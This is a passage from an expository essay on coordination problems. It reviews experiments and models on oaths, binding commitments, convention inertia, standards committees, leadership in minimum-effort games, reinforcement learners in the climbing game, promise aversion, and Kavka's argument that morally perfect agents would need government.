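An oath is a weaker kind of commitment because it leaves every option open and relies on people's reluctance to break their word. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2018) tested an oath in a game with a sender and a receiver. The receiver's payoff comes first.

| | Sender chooses l | Sender chooses r |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver plays safe | 9.75, 3 | 9.75, 3 |
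| Receiver relies on the sender | 3, 4.75 | 10, 5 |

The sender never does better by choosing l, and does worse with l if the receiver relies on them. But a selfish receiver gains only 0.25 by relying on a sender who chooses r and loses 6.75 by relying on one who chooses l, so the receiver needs to be more than 96 per cent confident that the sender will choose r to rely on them. A benevolent receiver would need to be only about 69 per cent confident.

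Senders could announce their choice before both players acted. In half the sessions, the experimenters first invited each participant, alone in a separate room, to sign a "solemn oath" to tell the truth throughout the experiment. Signing was voluntary and didn't affect pay. The oath increased efficient coordination by nearly 50 per cent. Senders were more truthful and receivers trusted them more.

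About 20 per cent of outcomes were still inefficient. Distrust doesn't seem to explain these failures, since receivers behaved much like people who played the same game with automated partners whose behaviour was certain.

It is less clear that an oath would help perfect act-utilitarians, because Hodgson's argument about promises applies to oaths too. The people in this experiment evidently gave some weight to having sworn, which made their announcements more reliable. Taping down a button doesn't depend on the agents giving weight to what they have sworn.

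### Commitments that clash

Two agents who commit at the same time may commit to actions that don't fit together. At the two doors, agents who called out could try again if they named the same door. If each had committed to a door at random without seeing the other's choice, they would have failed half the time, with no second chance. Charlotte and Emily could likewise ruin the lawn if each had already committed to crossing it.

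Whiff and Poof don't face this problem, because both would commit to pushing. Agents who need to do different things can avoid it by committing one after another, or by talking first to settle who will do what.

Calcagno and colleagues describe a stock-market trading experiment that shows binding choices aren't enough to rule out the worse equilibrium if everyone makes them at once. Before trading, participants communicated in a single round, which was completely binding in some sessions and completely non-binding in others. They reached both efficient and inefficient outcomes.

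### When the best option changes

A commitment can also hold agents to an option that later turns out to be worse. Suppose Whiff tapes the button down at noon, the outcome is settled at midnight, and there is a probability q that conditions change in between. If they do, pushing together will be worth only 2, while the other outcomes keep their values. Poof will still push, because with Whiff's button taped down the alternative is 0. The commitment is therefore worth

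10(1 − q) + 2q = 10 − 8q.

Agents who rely on talk instead can respond to the news. Suppose they hear it in time and always get 6 if conditions change. If conditions stay the same, talk leads them to push with probability s, and otherwise they get 6. Talk is then worth 6 + 4s(1 − q), so commitment is better only if s is below (1 − 2q)/(1 − q).

| Chance that conditions change | Value of commitment | Value of talk that always works | Success rate at which talk equals commitment |
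|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.6 | 89% |
| 25% | 8 | 9 | 67% |
| 40% | 6.8 | 8.4 | 33% |
| 50% | 6 | 8 | 0% |

If talk worked 86 per cent of the time, about as often as it did in Charness's stag hunts, it would be better than commitment whenever the chance of a change was above about 12 per cent.

Agents can reduce this drawback by attaching a penalty to an option instead of removing it. An example from LessWrong is having to pay money after failing to follow through. But an ordinary fine wouldn't deter a fully benevolent agent if the money went to someone who could use it equally well, so the penalty would have to destroy something of value. Whiff could arrange to lose more than 6 units by not pushing, which would make pushing the better choice even if Poof didn't push. Whiff could still stop and accept the penalty if pushing became disastrous.

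They could also add an exception to the commitment, such as "I will push unless the alarm sounds." This works well if both can hear the alarm, but if only Whiff can hear it, Poof won't know whether the commitment still holds.

Switches are more flexible than tape because Whiff and Poof can revise them until midnight. If bad news arrives in the afternoon and both hear it, not pushing becomes the best outcome, and the same theorem that implied they would push now implies they will switch back. News that arrives a few minutes before midnight will probably come too late for either of them to change.

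## Why is an established bad convention harder to leave?

A group can end up following a worse convention because the better one appeared later, or because its first attempts at the better one went badly. In both cases, its members have seen each other keep to the worse one.

Suppose Whiff knows nothing about Poof and treats every possible frequency of pushing as equally likely. The chance that Poof pushes is then 1/2, above the 3/8 that Whiff needs. After n rounds in which Poof doesn't push, Whiff's estimate falls to 1/(n + 2). A single round brings it down to 1/3, which is too low. After ten rounds, Poof would have to push six times in a row before Whiff should join in.

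Whiff could easily misread ten bad rounds. If Poof is eager to push but expects Whiff not to, Poof behaves exactly like an agent who will never push. The rounds may therefore reflect only what the two agents expected of each other. If Whiff treats them as evidence of what Poof is willing to do, Whiff will think the convention is more stable than it is.

The switch to a new convention can also cause losses. Suppose Whiff and Poof get 6 a day from the old convention and could get 10 from a new one, but one of them switches d days before the other and they get nothing in between. They gain from changing only if they use the new convention long enough to make up the loss. Over T days, including the gap, they get 10(T − d) by changing and 6T by staying, so T must be more than 2.5 times d. If the gap is a month, T must be more than two and a half months.

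When people change one at a time, the first to move bear most of this loss. Farrell and Saloner (1986) show in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that this can keep an industry on an old technology for too long. An industry can also switch too soon, because those who switch may ignore the loss to people left stranded on the old technology if the new one wins. Benevolent agents would count both losses in full, so they would not resist a worthwhile change merely because they had to go first, but they would still need to know whether anyone would follow.

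### Who will switch first?

The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner had studied that doubt a year earlier in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), which asked whether the benefits of compatibility could trap an industry in an inferior standard.

If all the firms have the same preferences, know this, and decide one after another whether to switch permanently, backward induction leads them all to switch. The ten agents joined their project for the same reason when they decided in turn. Each firm can count on the later ones to follow, so they don't need to communicate.

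The trap appears when each firm is unsure how much the others want the change. In Farrell and Saloner's model, two firms each have two chances to switch, so either can move first and the other can follow. In an example with that structure, each firm gets 6 if both keep the old standard, 2 if it alone stays on the old one, and 0 if it alone switches. Its payoff if both switch depends on how much it wants the change, which only it knows.

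| Attitude | Share of firms | Payoff if both switch |
|---|---|---|
| Keen | 20% | 12 |
| Mild | 40% | 8 |
| Reluctant | 15% | 4 |
| Opposed | 25% | 1 |

Every firm except an opposed one will follow if the other has switched. Even a reluctant firm would rather switch and get 4 than stay behind and get 2. A firm that moves first therefore has a 75 per cent chance of being followed.

A keen firm starts, because it gets 9 on average by starting and 7.2 by waiting to see whether the other starts. A mild firm gets 6 by starting and 6.4 by waiting, so it waits. If both firms are mild, neither starts, and each gets 6 although both would prefer to switch and get 8. Farrell and Saloner call this failure to change excess inertia.

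Now suppose each firm can say beforehand, at no cost, whether it is for or against a joint switch. Two mild firms will both say they are for it, and then switch. Reluctant and opposed firms have no reason to pretend to be in favour, because they prefer the old standard.

Talk can also block a change that would have done good overall. Without talk, a keen firm switches first and a reluctant one follows, which raises their combined payoff from 12 to 16. With talk, the reluctant firm says it is against switching. The keen firm can't tell whether the other firm is reluctant and would follow, or opposed and wouldn't. Only 37.5 per cent of the firms that say they are against switching are reluctant, so the keen firm would get 4.5 on average by switching first. It gets 6 by staying, so it stays.

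| Pair of firms | Total without talk | Total with talk |
|---|---|---|
| Both mild | 12 | 16 |
| Keen and reluctant | 16 | 12 |
| Keen and opposed | 2 | 12 |

Talk helps on balance in this example, raising the average total from 13.0 to 14.4. Much of the gain comes from the last row, where a keen firm would otherwise have switched without the other following. Farrell and Saloner show more generally that talk removes the inertia between firms that both want the change, but can make inertia worse when their preferences differ.

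The damage in the second row depends on the firms being selfish. A reluctant firm that cared about the total would be glad to switch, because it would lose only 2 while the keen firm would gain 6. Two benevolent firms could tell each other how much each would gain or lose, and switch if the sum were positive. Saying only "for" or "against" wouldn't be enough, because the keen firm needs to know how much the other would lose.

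### Talking it over or going ahead

A group's history can also divide it over which convention to adopt next. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, point out that replacing existing equipment is expensive, so firms usually favour whichever new standard preserves their own investments. They may agree that they need a common standard but disagree about which one.

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares three ways firms can coordinate. In a committee, firms negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, they don't talk, and they coordinate if one firm commits and the rest follow. In a mixture of the two, firms negotiate, but any of them may go ahead alone.

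As Farrell and Simcoe explain, the committee is a war of attrition, where each side holds out hoping the other will give way. The market is a race to grab a prize, and both sides lose if they grab at the same time. The committee therefore reaches agreement more often, but the market produces a result sooner.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose two firms prefer different standards. Each gets 10 if both adopt the one it prefers, 8 if both adopt the other, and 4 if they end up incompatible. Each round of delay reduces their eventual payoffs by 5 per cent.

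In the committee, each firm either insists or gives way in each round. If exactly one gives way, they agree. Otherwise, including when both give way, they try again. In the market, each firm either commits or waits. If only one commits, the other follows, but if both commit in the same round, they are stuck with incompatible standards. In the mixture, a firm may insist, give way or commit. The table shows what happens in equilibrium if the two firms behave alike.

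| | Average number of rounds | Chance of ending up incompatible | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 3.7 | 0% | 7.92 |
| Market | 1.5 | 27% | 7.48 |
| Mixture | 1.5 | 17% | 7.96 |

These payoffs follow the ranking that Farrell and Saloner derive. The committee does better than the market despite being slower, because incompatibility does more harm than delay. The mixture does better still, since a firm that is tired of waiting can end the negotiation by moving unilaterally. Farrell and Saloner also find that the mixture works more like a committee when coordination matters more relative to the firms' conflict.

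Farrell and Simcoe see a similar mixture in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Its informal motto is "rough consensus and running code". Engineers are expected to agree on the main points but don't have to settle every issue in committee before building something.

Benevolent firms would have little use for these mechanisms. Both standards give them the same total, 18, so they could toss a coin in the first round and get 9 each on average. Farrell and Simcoe say that when people share goals and an idea of quality, choosing a standard is mostly a matter of communication, and they can settle it by holding a meeting or appointing a leader.

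Delay is sometimes useful because it reveals which proposal is better. In a later model by Farrell and Simcoe (2009), each side privately knows the quality of its own proposal, and the side with the better one holds out longer. Choosing at random immediately may be better or worse than waiting, depending on how much the extra quality is worth. A neutral outsider who can break a deadlock may improve on both, even without knowing which proposal is better.

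### Leaders in groups that have already failed

In these models the firms know that the present standard is only one possibility, and they reason correctly about the rest. Experimenters have also tested what happens after people have spent several rounds failing together. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2017), in *Communication, leadership and coordination failure*, had 252 students in Nottingham play a minimum-effort game in fixed groups of four. The instructions described them as employees of a firm. Each chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

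200 + 6 × (lowest effort in the group) − 5 × (own effort).

Each player gets 240 points if all four choose 40, and 200 if all four choose 0. But a player who chooses 40 while anyone else chooses 0 gets nothing. Compared with choosing 0, choosing 40 gains a player 40 points if the other three also choose 40, and loses 200 otherwise. A selfish player should therefore choose 40 only if there is more than an 83 per cent chance that all three others will too. Dong and colleagues chose these payoffs because they reliably lead groups into the worst equilibrium.

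After ten rounds without a leader, the lowest effort was zero in 32 of 35 groups. In 27 of those 32, the experimenters then made one randomly chosen player the leader for ten more rounds. In some groups the leader suggested an effort level, and then all four players chose at the same time. In others the leader chose an effort first, and the other three saw it before choosing their own. The remaining five groups continued without a leader.

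The leaders at first raised average effort in their groups to about 14 in the next round, and 48 of the 108 players increased their effort. But the lowest effort in each group hardly changed, so the players who tried harder mostly lost points. Effort soon fell back, and by the twentieth round the lowest effort was zero again in all 27 groups.

Other groups had a leader from the start.

| Groups | Lowest effort above zero after ten rounds |
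|---|---|
| New, no leader | 3 of 35 |
| New, leader suggests an effort | 4 of 14 |
| New, leader chooses first | 5 of 14 |
| Already stuck, either kind of leader | 0 of 27 |

Leaders helped new groups, though most of these groups still failed. After the experimenters removed the leaders, the number of successful groups fell from nine to five within ten rounds. Moving first had no detectable advantage over making a suggestion, even though only the first movers had committed themselves.

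Dong and colleagues asked every follower how much effort they would choose for each effort the leader might suggest or choose. Most either matched the leader or chose zero whatever the leader did. In stuck groups whose leader could only suggest an effort, about 30 per cent of followers would at first have answered a suggestion of 40 with zero, rising to about 75 per cent by the last round. If the three followers decide independently, the chance that they all choose something above zero falls from 34 per cent to under 2 per cent.

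Leaders were partly to blame. *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports that 6 of the 14 leaders who made suggestions in new groups ignored their own suggestion in the first round. On average they suggested 30 and chose 21. In 22 of the 58 groups with leaders, a different choice by the leader would have raised the group's lowest effort in the leader's first round. But given how followers in general responded, no leader or follower could expect to earn more by choosing anything other than zero.

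A benevolent follower who sees the leader choose 40 should match it if each of the other two followers is more than about 46 per cent likely to do so, compared with 91 per cent for a selfish follower. This lower threshold would probably have rescued many of the new groups.

Benevolence makes much less difference to the leader. Suppose only the current round matters and each follower either matches the leader's 40 or chooses zero. A selfish leader should choose 40 only if each follower is more than 94 per cent likely to match it. A benevolent leader has a threshold of about 92 per cent, after counting both the benefit to the whole group and the effort that matching followers waste if another chooses zero. A conditional pledge would avoid the risk of wasted effort, since nobody would have to make an effort unless all four had signed.

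### Better messages or better pay?

The leaders in Nottingham could communicate only a single number. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper, who designed the payoffs that Dong and colleagues used, had more success with groups that were already stuck.

In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Brandts and Cooper increased the reward for coordinating. If the 6 in the formula above became 10, for example, a selfish player would need only a 50 per cent chance, instead of 83 per cent, that everyone else would match a higher effort. The increases improved coordination, but large ones worked no better than small ones. When Brandts and Cooper later cut the reward, groups that had reached a higher effort mostly stayed there. A temporary bonus can therefore have a lasting effect, because a good history is also hard to leave.

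This is hard to explain by incentives alone, since a larger reward should persuade more people to take the risk. The increase may have served as a signal to start again, which everyone saw at the same time. Even the five groups in Nottingham that never had a leader raised their effort a little when a new block of rounds began.

In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), Brandts and Cooper gave each group a manager who could raise the employees' bonus and write to them. Communication did more than money to get groups out of the low-effort equilibrium. The most effective managers asked for a specific, high level of effort, explained that everyone would gain from it and implied that the pay was good.

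With Roberto Weber, they later compared randomly chosen leaders with elected ones in *Legitimacy, Communication, and Leadership in the Turnaround Game* (2015). Messages again worked better than higher rewards, and elected leaders did better than randomly chosen ones, partly because they wrote more useful messages. Nearly all groups with both an elected leader and a higher reward reached full efficiency.

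Talk can therefore get a group out of a bad equilibrium, though the Nottingham results alone might suggest otherwise. But it may need to do more than name the better option, which people in these groups could already see in the payoff table. A manager who explains the benefits to everyone at once gives each employee a reason to think the others have changed their minds too. A bare "40" doesn't address the doubt that keeps the group stuck, because each player still has to guess how the others will respond.

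### Learning to settle for less

Agents can get stuck in this way without distrusting each other, just by learning accurately from experience. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998), using simple programs that learn by trial and error in common-payoff games. One of these games, the climbing game, has the following payoffs.

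| | A chooses 1 | A chooses 2 | A chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B chooses 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B chooses 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B chooses 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best equilibrium is worth 11, and a worse one is worth 7. In the simplest version, each learner keeps a running estimate of what each of its own actions earns. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, less often as time goes on.

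At first, both learners choose roughly at random. Action 1 then earns each of them about −6 on average, because the other often chooses action 2. Action 3 never earns less than 0, and averages about 3.7 for A and 1.7 for B. Both learners therefore move to action 3 and get 5.

They then recover part of the loss. Suppose that each agent, when experimenting, tries its other two actions equally often. While A sticks mostly to action 3, B could get 6 instead of 5 by choosing action 2, but would get −30 whenever A experimented with action 1. B gains on average from switching once A experiments in fewer than 8 per cent of rounds. Once B has switched and experiments in fewer than about 5 per cent of rounds, A also does better with action 2. They then get 7, and Claus and Boutilier found that learners who reached this point stayed there.

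Both learners would have to choose action 1 in the same round to get 11. If each experiments in 5 per cent of rounds, this happens about once in 1,600 rounds, while a learner who tries action 1 alone nearly always gets −30. Each learner is therefore right to rate action 1 poorly, given what the other is doing. Letting the learners see each other's actions doesn't help much, because each sees a partner who hardly ever chooses action 1.

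The safe third action is a large part of why A and B move away from the best equilibrium before they have any chance to discover it. If they had only the first two actions and each was equally likely to choose either, action 1 would earn −9.5 on average and action 2 would earn −11.5, so both would learn to prefer action 1.

Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller, in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2000), later had each learner ignore bad results and remember only the best reward it had received for each action, on the assumption that the other learner would eventually do its part. Two such learners reach 11 in the climbing game, because a single success with action 1 outweighs any number of failures. But this optimism is risky if payoffs vary by chance, since one lucky result can make a poor action look like the best.

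Spiros Kapetanakis, Daniel Kudenko and Malcolm Strens dealt with that problem in *Learning to Coordinate Using Commitment Sequences in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2005). Their learners follow a shared timetable. Each picks an action and must repeat it at a series of set times, whatever happens in between. If both pick action 1 for the same series, they can average the results to estimate how good that combination is. The learners can't see each other's actions and send no messages, but they almost always find the best equilibrium, even when the payoffs are noisy.

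## What changes when agents disagree or are only partly benevolent?

The learners in the climbing game always received the same reward, so once they found the best combination, neither had a reason to leave it. Agents who favour themselves, or who disagree about what is good, may have a reason to leave. The outcome they would all prefer may therefore not be an equilibrium, in which case their problem is no longer which equilibrium to choose.

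### When cooperation stops being an equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma that Charness used alongside the stag hunts shows where this happens. The first player's payoff comes first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 90, 90 | 10, 120 |
| First player defects | 120, 10 | 70, 70 |

Suppose each player gives the other's payoff an altruism weight of w. If the other cooperates, a player values cooperating at 90 + 90w and defecting at 120 + 10w. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium only if

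90 + 90w ≥ 120 + 10w,

which means that w must be at least 3/8. Below that weight, each player does better by defecting even if the other is certain to cooperate. A promise to cooperate is then worthless in a single play, and something has to bind the players.

Above 3/8, they face a choice of equilibria again. A player who expects the other to defect values cooperating at 10 + 120w and defecting at 70 + 70w, so defecting is better for any weight up to 1. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium even for fully benevolent players. They compare totals of 180 if both cooperate, 140 if both defect and 130 if only one cooperates, which gives them the same kind of problem as Whiff and Poof. (In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, a lone cooperator raised the total, so benevolent players always cooperated.)

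Aumann's difficulty with announcements applies to players with weights between 3/8 and 5/6, because a player who planned to defect would still gain by promising to cooperate.

| Altruism weight of both players | Is mutual cooperation an equilibrium? | Does a speaker who plans to defect gain by misleading? | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Yes | Never enough |
| 1/4 | No | Yes | Never enough |
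| 1/2 | Yes | Yes | 78 per cent |
| 3/4 | Yes | Yes | 43 per cent |
| 1 | Yes | No | 17 per cent |

Few of Charness's students cooperated, but this doesn't show that most had weights below 3/8. With so few cooperating, even a student with a weight of 1/2 should have defected, because that student would have needed to be 78 per cent confident that their partner would cooperate.

The threshold also determines how much commitment the players need. At weights above 3/8, one player's visible commitment to cooperate is enough, because the other will then want to cooperate. Below 3/8, the other would defect, so both must be bound. They could sign a contract that takes effect only if both sign, or face a penalty for defecting. With a weight of 1/4, a penalty of 10 points is enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but ruling out mutual defection takes more than 47.5 points. A penalty between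 those figures leaves two equilibria, and talk could then help the players reach the better one.

### Promises that people dislike breaking

Many people feel bad about breaking their word even when nobody can punish them for it, so a promise falls somewhere between cheap talk and a binding commitment. But the feeling can be weak, and most senders in Charness's study broke a promise to cooperate for a gain worth about 20 to 40 US cents.

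Heller and Sturrock (2019), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, examine how strong the psychological penalty for breaking a promise should be. In their model, two partners in a joint project each promise a level of effort and then choose how hard to work. Each partner's effort is worth more when the other works harder, but each would like to do slightly less than the other. If breaking a promise carries no penalty, this undercutting continues until neither partner does anything. Heller and Sturrock then add a psychological penalty that rises ever more steeply as effort departs from the promise.

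Suppose, for example, that each partner can work up to 10 hours. Each gets the product of the two partners' hours, minus 0.55 times the square of their own hours. If both work 10 hours, each gets 45. But the best reply to 10 hours is about 9.1, the best reply to 9.1 is about 8.3, and so on down to zero. Now suppose that a partner whose hours differ from the promised number by d also feels a loss of λd²/2, where λ measures how much the partner dislikes breaking promises.

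| Aversion of both partners (λ) | Hours each promises | Hours each works | Payoff to each, before guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.0 | 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 37 |
| 7.5 | 10 | 9.9 | 44 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When aversion is very low, a promise barely affects what anyone does, so the partners undercut each other as before. With moderate aversion, between about 0.03 and 7.8 in this example, a high promise makes the speaker work harder. That makes the listener's effort more valuable, so the listener works harder too. Each partner therefore gains by promising more than the other, until both promise the maximum. They then work a little less than they promised.

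Very high aversion to breaking promises fails because each partner will do almost exactly what they promised, whatever the other promised. A generous promise therefore no longer encourages the other to work. Choosing a promise becomes the same as choosing an effort, so the partners now undercut each other when they make promises, each promising slightly less than the other.

Heller and Sturrock find that very weak and very strong aversions to breaking promises also do badly when the aversion is the same however large the breach. If only one partner has a strong aversion, that partner in effect moves first and the other follows. The paper also shows that a population can settle on the most productive moderate level if partners are likely enough to know each other's aversion. People then have a reason to be moderately reliable, because others respond to it.

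Altruism can partly substitute for guilt. In the example, an altruism weight above 1/10 would make 10 hours each an equilibrium even without guilt. Doing nothing would remain an equilibrium, so the partners might still need to talk.

### When each knows only their own preference

Agents may agree that they need a shared convention but prefer different ones, without knowing each other's preferences. Heller and Kuzmics (2021), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, give the example of two pedestrians who suddenly meet face to face. Both want to avoid a collision, but each may prefer to pass on a particular side because of where they are going next. Firms that want to divide up a market illegally have a similar problem. In a series of US radio licence auctions in 1997, some firms used the last digits of their bids to indicate which regions they wanted.

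In the basic model, two players each choose left or right and get nothing unless their choices match. Each player has a type u between 0 and 1, which only that player knows. A player of type u gets u if both choose right and 1 − u if both choose left. The players simultaneously send each other a message before they choose.

This game has many equilibria, including ones in which the players ignore the messages and often miscoordinate. Heller and Kuzmics keep only those that are communication-proof. An equilibrium passes this test if, once the players have heard the first messages, another chance to talk would not let them move to an equilibrium that is better for one and no worse for the other. They prove that all the surviving equilibria have three properties:

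- The players never miscoordinate.
- If both prefer the same side, they choose it.
- Their messages reveal which side they prefer, but not how strongly.

In a simple example, each agent says "left" or "right". If they name the same side, they both take it, and otherwise they both go left. They could instead use extra messages to settle disagreements at random.

Suppose all types are equally likely. Two players who always went left without talking would average 0.5 each. With the simple rule, they agree half the time, and each then averages 0.75. When they disagree, one averages 0.75 and the other 0.25, so the overall average is 0.625. Someone who knew both types and chose the side with the higher total payoff could raise it to about 0.667, so talk achieves three-quarters of the possible gain.

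Once the players know their own types, no other arrangement could make some types better off without making others worse off. But before learning their types, both would prefer an arrangement that took account of how strongly each player cared. Suppose one player gets 0.6 from right and 0.4 from left, while the other gets 0.1 from right and 0.9 from left. Going right gives them a total of 0.7 and going left gives them 1.3, so a rule that sends them right whenever they disagree would lose nearly half the available value.

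Selfish players can't settle a disagreement by asking how strongly each cares, because they would exaggerate. Fully benevolent players would answer honestly, since both want the higher total payoff. Partial altruists would still exaggerate in some cases. Suppose the stronger reported preference wins, and a player with an altruism weight of 1/2 gains 0.2 from their favourite side. They would want that side to win against any opposing preference weaker than 0.4, so they would have a reason to exaggerate if they expected one between 0.2 and 0.4.

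Talk is less reliable when a player's favourite option is also the riskier one, as in a stag hunt. Heller and Kuzmics show that in such games, some equilibria with miscoordination can persist even if the players talk further.

### Impartial agents who disagree

People who care about everyone equally can still have different aims if they disagree about what does the most good. They can then face a prisoner's dilemma. Regan's proof that benevolent agents can't face one assumes that they all maximise the same total.

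Suppose Ida and Max each have a day to give to charity. Ida thinks a day spent on clinics does 3 units of good and a day spent on schools does none. Max thinks the reverse. Both think a day spent on clean water does 2. The table shows how much good each thinks their two days do in total, with Ida's estimate first.

| | Max works on water | Max works on schools |
|---|---|---|
| Ida works on water | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
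| Ida works on clinics | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Ida thinks she will do 1 more unit of good by working on clinics than on water, whatever Max does. Max thinks the same about schools. So Ida works on clinics and Max on schools, which each estimates will achieve 3 units in total, although both think they would achieve 4 if they both worked on water. Neither is selfish, so caring more about each other wouldn't help.

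If Ida and Max disagree about facts, talking may remove the problem. Ida may have read studies of clinics and Max studies of schools, and they could compare what they know. But a benevolent speaker can have a motive to mislead a single listener unless they agree on the value of every outcome. If Ida is sure Max has misunderstood the evidence, she may think exaggerating the case for clinics would do good. Max would then have a reason to discount what she says.

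Disagreement about values is harder to settle by sharing evidence, though being unsure of one's own values can help. Suppose Ida and Max each think the other's view might be correct. If Ida puts that chance above 1 in 3, she expects a day on clinics to do less than 2 units of good, so she prefers to work on water. If Max is equally unsure, he also prefers water, and they reach the compromise without binding themselves to it.

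### Kavka's angels

James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Gregory Kavka's *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995) argues that angels would still need government because they would disagree. Kavka's angels are morally blameless but have limited knowledge and intelligence. They can honestly disagree about how widely a moral principle applies, what moral terms mean, or what a principle requires in a particular case.

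The argument has five steps.

1. Angels take morality seriously, so some of their disagreements concern things they think matter a great deal.
2. Many angels will settle such disputes by discussion and compromise. But some rank other moral values above peaceful agreement, and will settle only on their own terms. Kavka calls them uncompromisers.
3. Uncompromisers get their way against compromisers. If angels tend to adopt dispositions that succeed, more and more of them will refuse to compromise.
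4. Two uncompromisers can't settle a dispute with each other, so disputes fester.
5. A government can end these disputes. It gives both sides a reason to give way, and assures anyone who accepts a compromise that the other side will keep to it.

Kavka defines a government as a body that has the power to enforce its decisions and claims the right to do so. It doesn't have to be a good one, so a gang that controls an area and claims authority there would count.

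The third step depends on how bad a festering dispute is. Suppose that, by an angel's own standards, a compromise is worth 3, getting their way is worth 4 and giving in is worth 1. If a festering dispute is worth 2, uncompromisers do better against everyone and eventually take over. If it is worth 0, they do badly against each other, and their share of the population settles at one half.

Kavka also considers avengers, who resemble the grudgers in Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. They compromise with everyone except those who have treated them badly. Kavka accepts that a population can be in equilibrium when either avengers or uncompromisers dominate it. Avengers settle disputes with each other, so part of the angels' problem is reaching the better equilibrium, and they might not need a government for that.

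### A way to decide or a way to enforce?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a different society of angels, who have enough reason to obey the law without any threat of punishment. Lukina explains in *Angels, Demons, Us* that Raz thought they would still need law. They may disagree about values and policies, so they need a legislature to set common rules and courts to interpret those rules and fill the gaps. They can also damage each other's property by mistake, so they need to know who must put it right. Lukina finds a similar idea in Thomas Aquinas, who thought that even people without sin would need someone to direct them, because many people pursue many different things.

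None of these functions requires punishment, but Raz assumes that the angels will obey. To tell whether a decision needs enforcement, we can ask whether each person would follow it if they expected everyone else to.

Suppose Ida and Max agree to build a clinic but disagree about where. Ida thinks the northern site would be worth 10 and the southern one 8, and Max thinks the reverse. Neither can build a clinic alone. If an arbitrator or a coin toss selects the southern site, Ida will go along with it because 8 is better than nothing, so she and Max need only a way to choose the site.

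An arbitrator who told them both to work on clean water would have less success. If Max obeyed, Ida would think she could do 5 units of good instead of 4 by switching to clinics, and Max would think the same about schools if Ida obeyed. This decision needs enforcement, or at least a commitment that neither can easily break.

Kavka uses a similar point against the suggestion that angels could set up voluntary arbitration. Angels who rank other values above agreement and promise-keeping will either refuse to promise to obey the arbitrator or break their promise when something more important is at stake. If the arbitrator can force them to comply, the angels have a government. This is a good reply in the case of clean water, but it doesn't apply to the clinic, because Ida accepts the southern site to get a clinic built, whether or not she values agreement for its own sake.

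The assurance Kavka discusses doesn't always require enforcement either. An angel who is willing to keep a compromise if the other side does may only need to see the other side keeping it, or to sign a conditional pledge. Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, discuss a pledge in which each person contributes $100 towards a public good, and the organiser returns each $100 with an extra $10 if the contributions fall short of the target.

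People who expect this pledge to fail still have a reason to sign it, because they would gain $10, which an ordinary conditional pledge doesn't offer. But the bonus only moves money between people, as an ordinary fine does, so it gives a fully benevolent person little reason to sign.

Enforcement is hardest to avoid with Kavka's uncompromisers. An impartial person might refuse to compromise after weighing the consequences, though Brennan and Freiman doubt that anyone who would rather fight than accept a peaceful settlement could be morally perfect. Suppose Ida believes that a ruling will do D units of harm, and that defying it will cause C units of harm and have a probability p of overturning it. She should defy it if pD is greater than C. If her chance of success is 1 in 5, she will defy any ruling that she thinks does more than five times as much harm as the conflict would.

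Ordinary punishment may do little to deter such a person. If Ida thinks a thousand lives are at stake, a year in prison adds little to C, because she counts her own suffering no more than anyone else's. A government would be more likely to deter her by making resistance futile, which reduces p. Kavka notes that resisters may not know the government has enough force to do this.

Brennan and Freiman also argue that a government could make the conflict worse, because uncompromisers would have the most reason to seize control of it. Losers who would fight on after arbitration might also fight on after an election. This is a serious problem for Kavka's solution, but Kavka didn't assume that angels in power would be harmless. He also planned to argue against Madison's further claim that a government of angels would need no controls.

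### Institutions for people who share a goal

Even people who agree about what is good may need institutions to tell them what to do. In *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, Bailey (1997) points out that the principle of utility by itself gives no one a definite responsibility, as the case of Whiff and Poof illustrates.

Bailey answers by treating institutions as equilibria that give people specific responsibilities. Suppose two lifeguards share a long beach, and the rule is that each watches one half. Each does the most good by watching their own half as long as the other does the same, so neither needs the threat of punishment to keep to the rule.

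In Bailey's theory, people can still use the principle of utility to judge which institutions are better. But a worse institution can give people responsibilities as definite as a better one would. If most swimmers gather at one end of the beach, two lifeguards might save more lives by dividing it into a short crowded section and a long quiet one rather than in half. A lifeguard who sees this can't safely adopt the new division alone, because the other would still be watching the old half and some swimmers might go unwatched.
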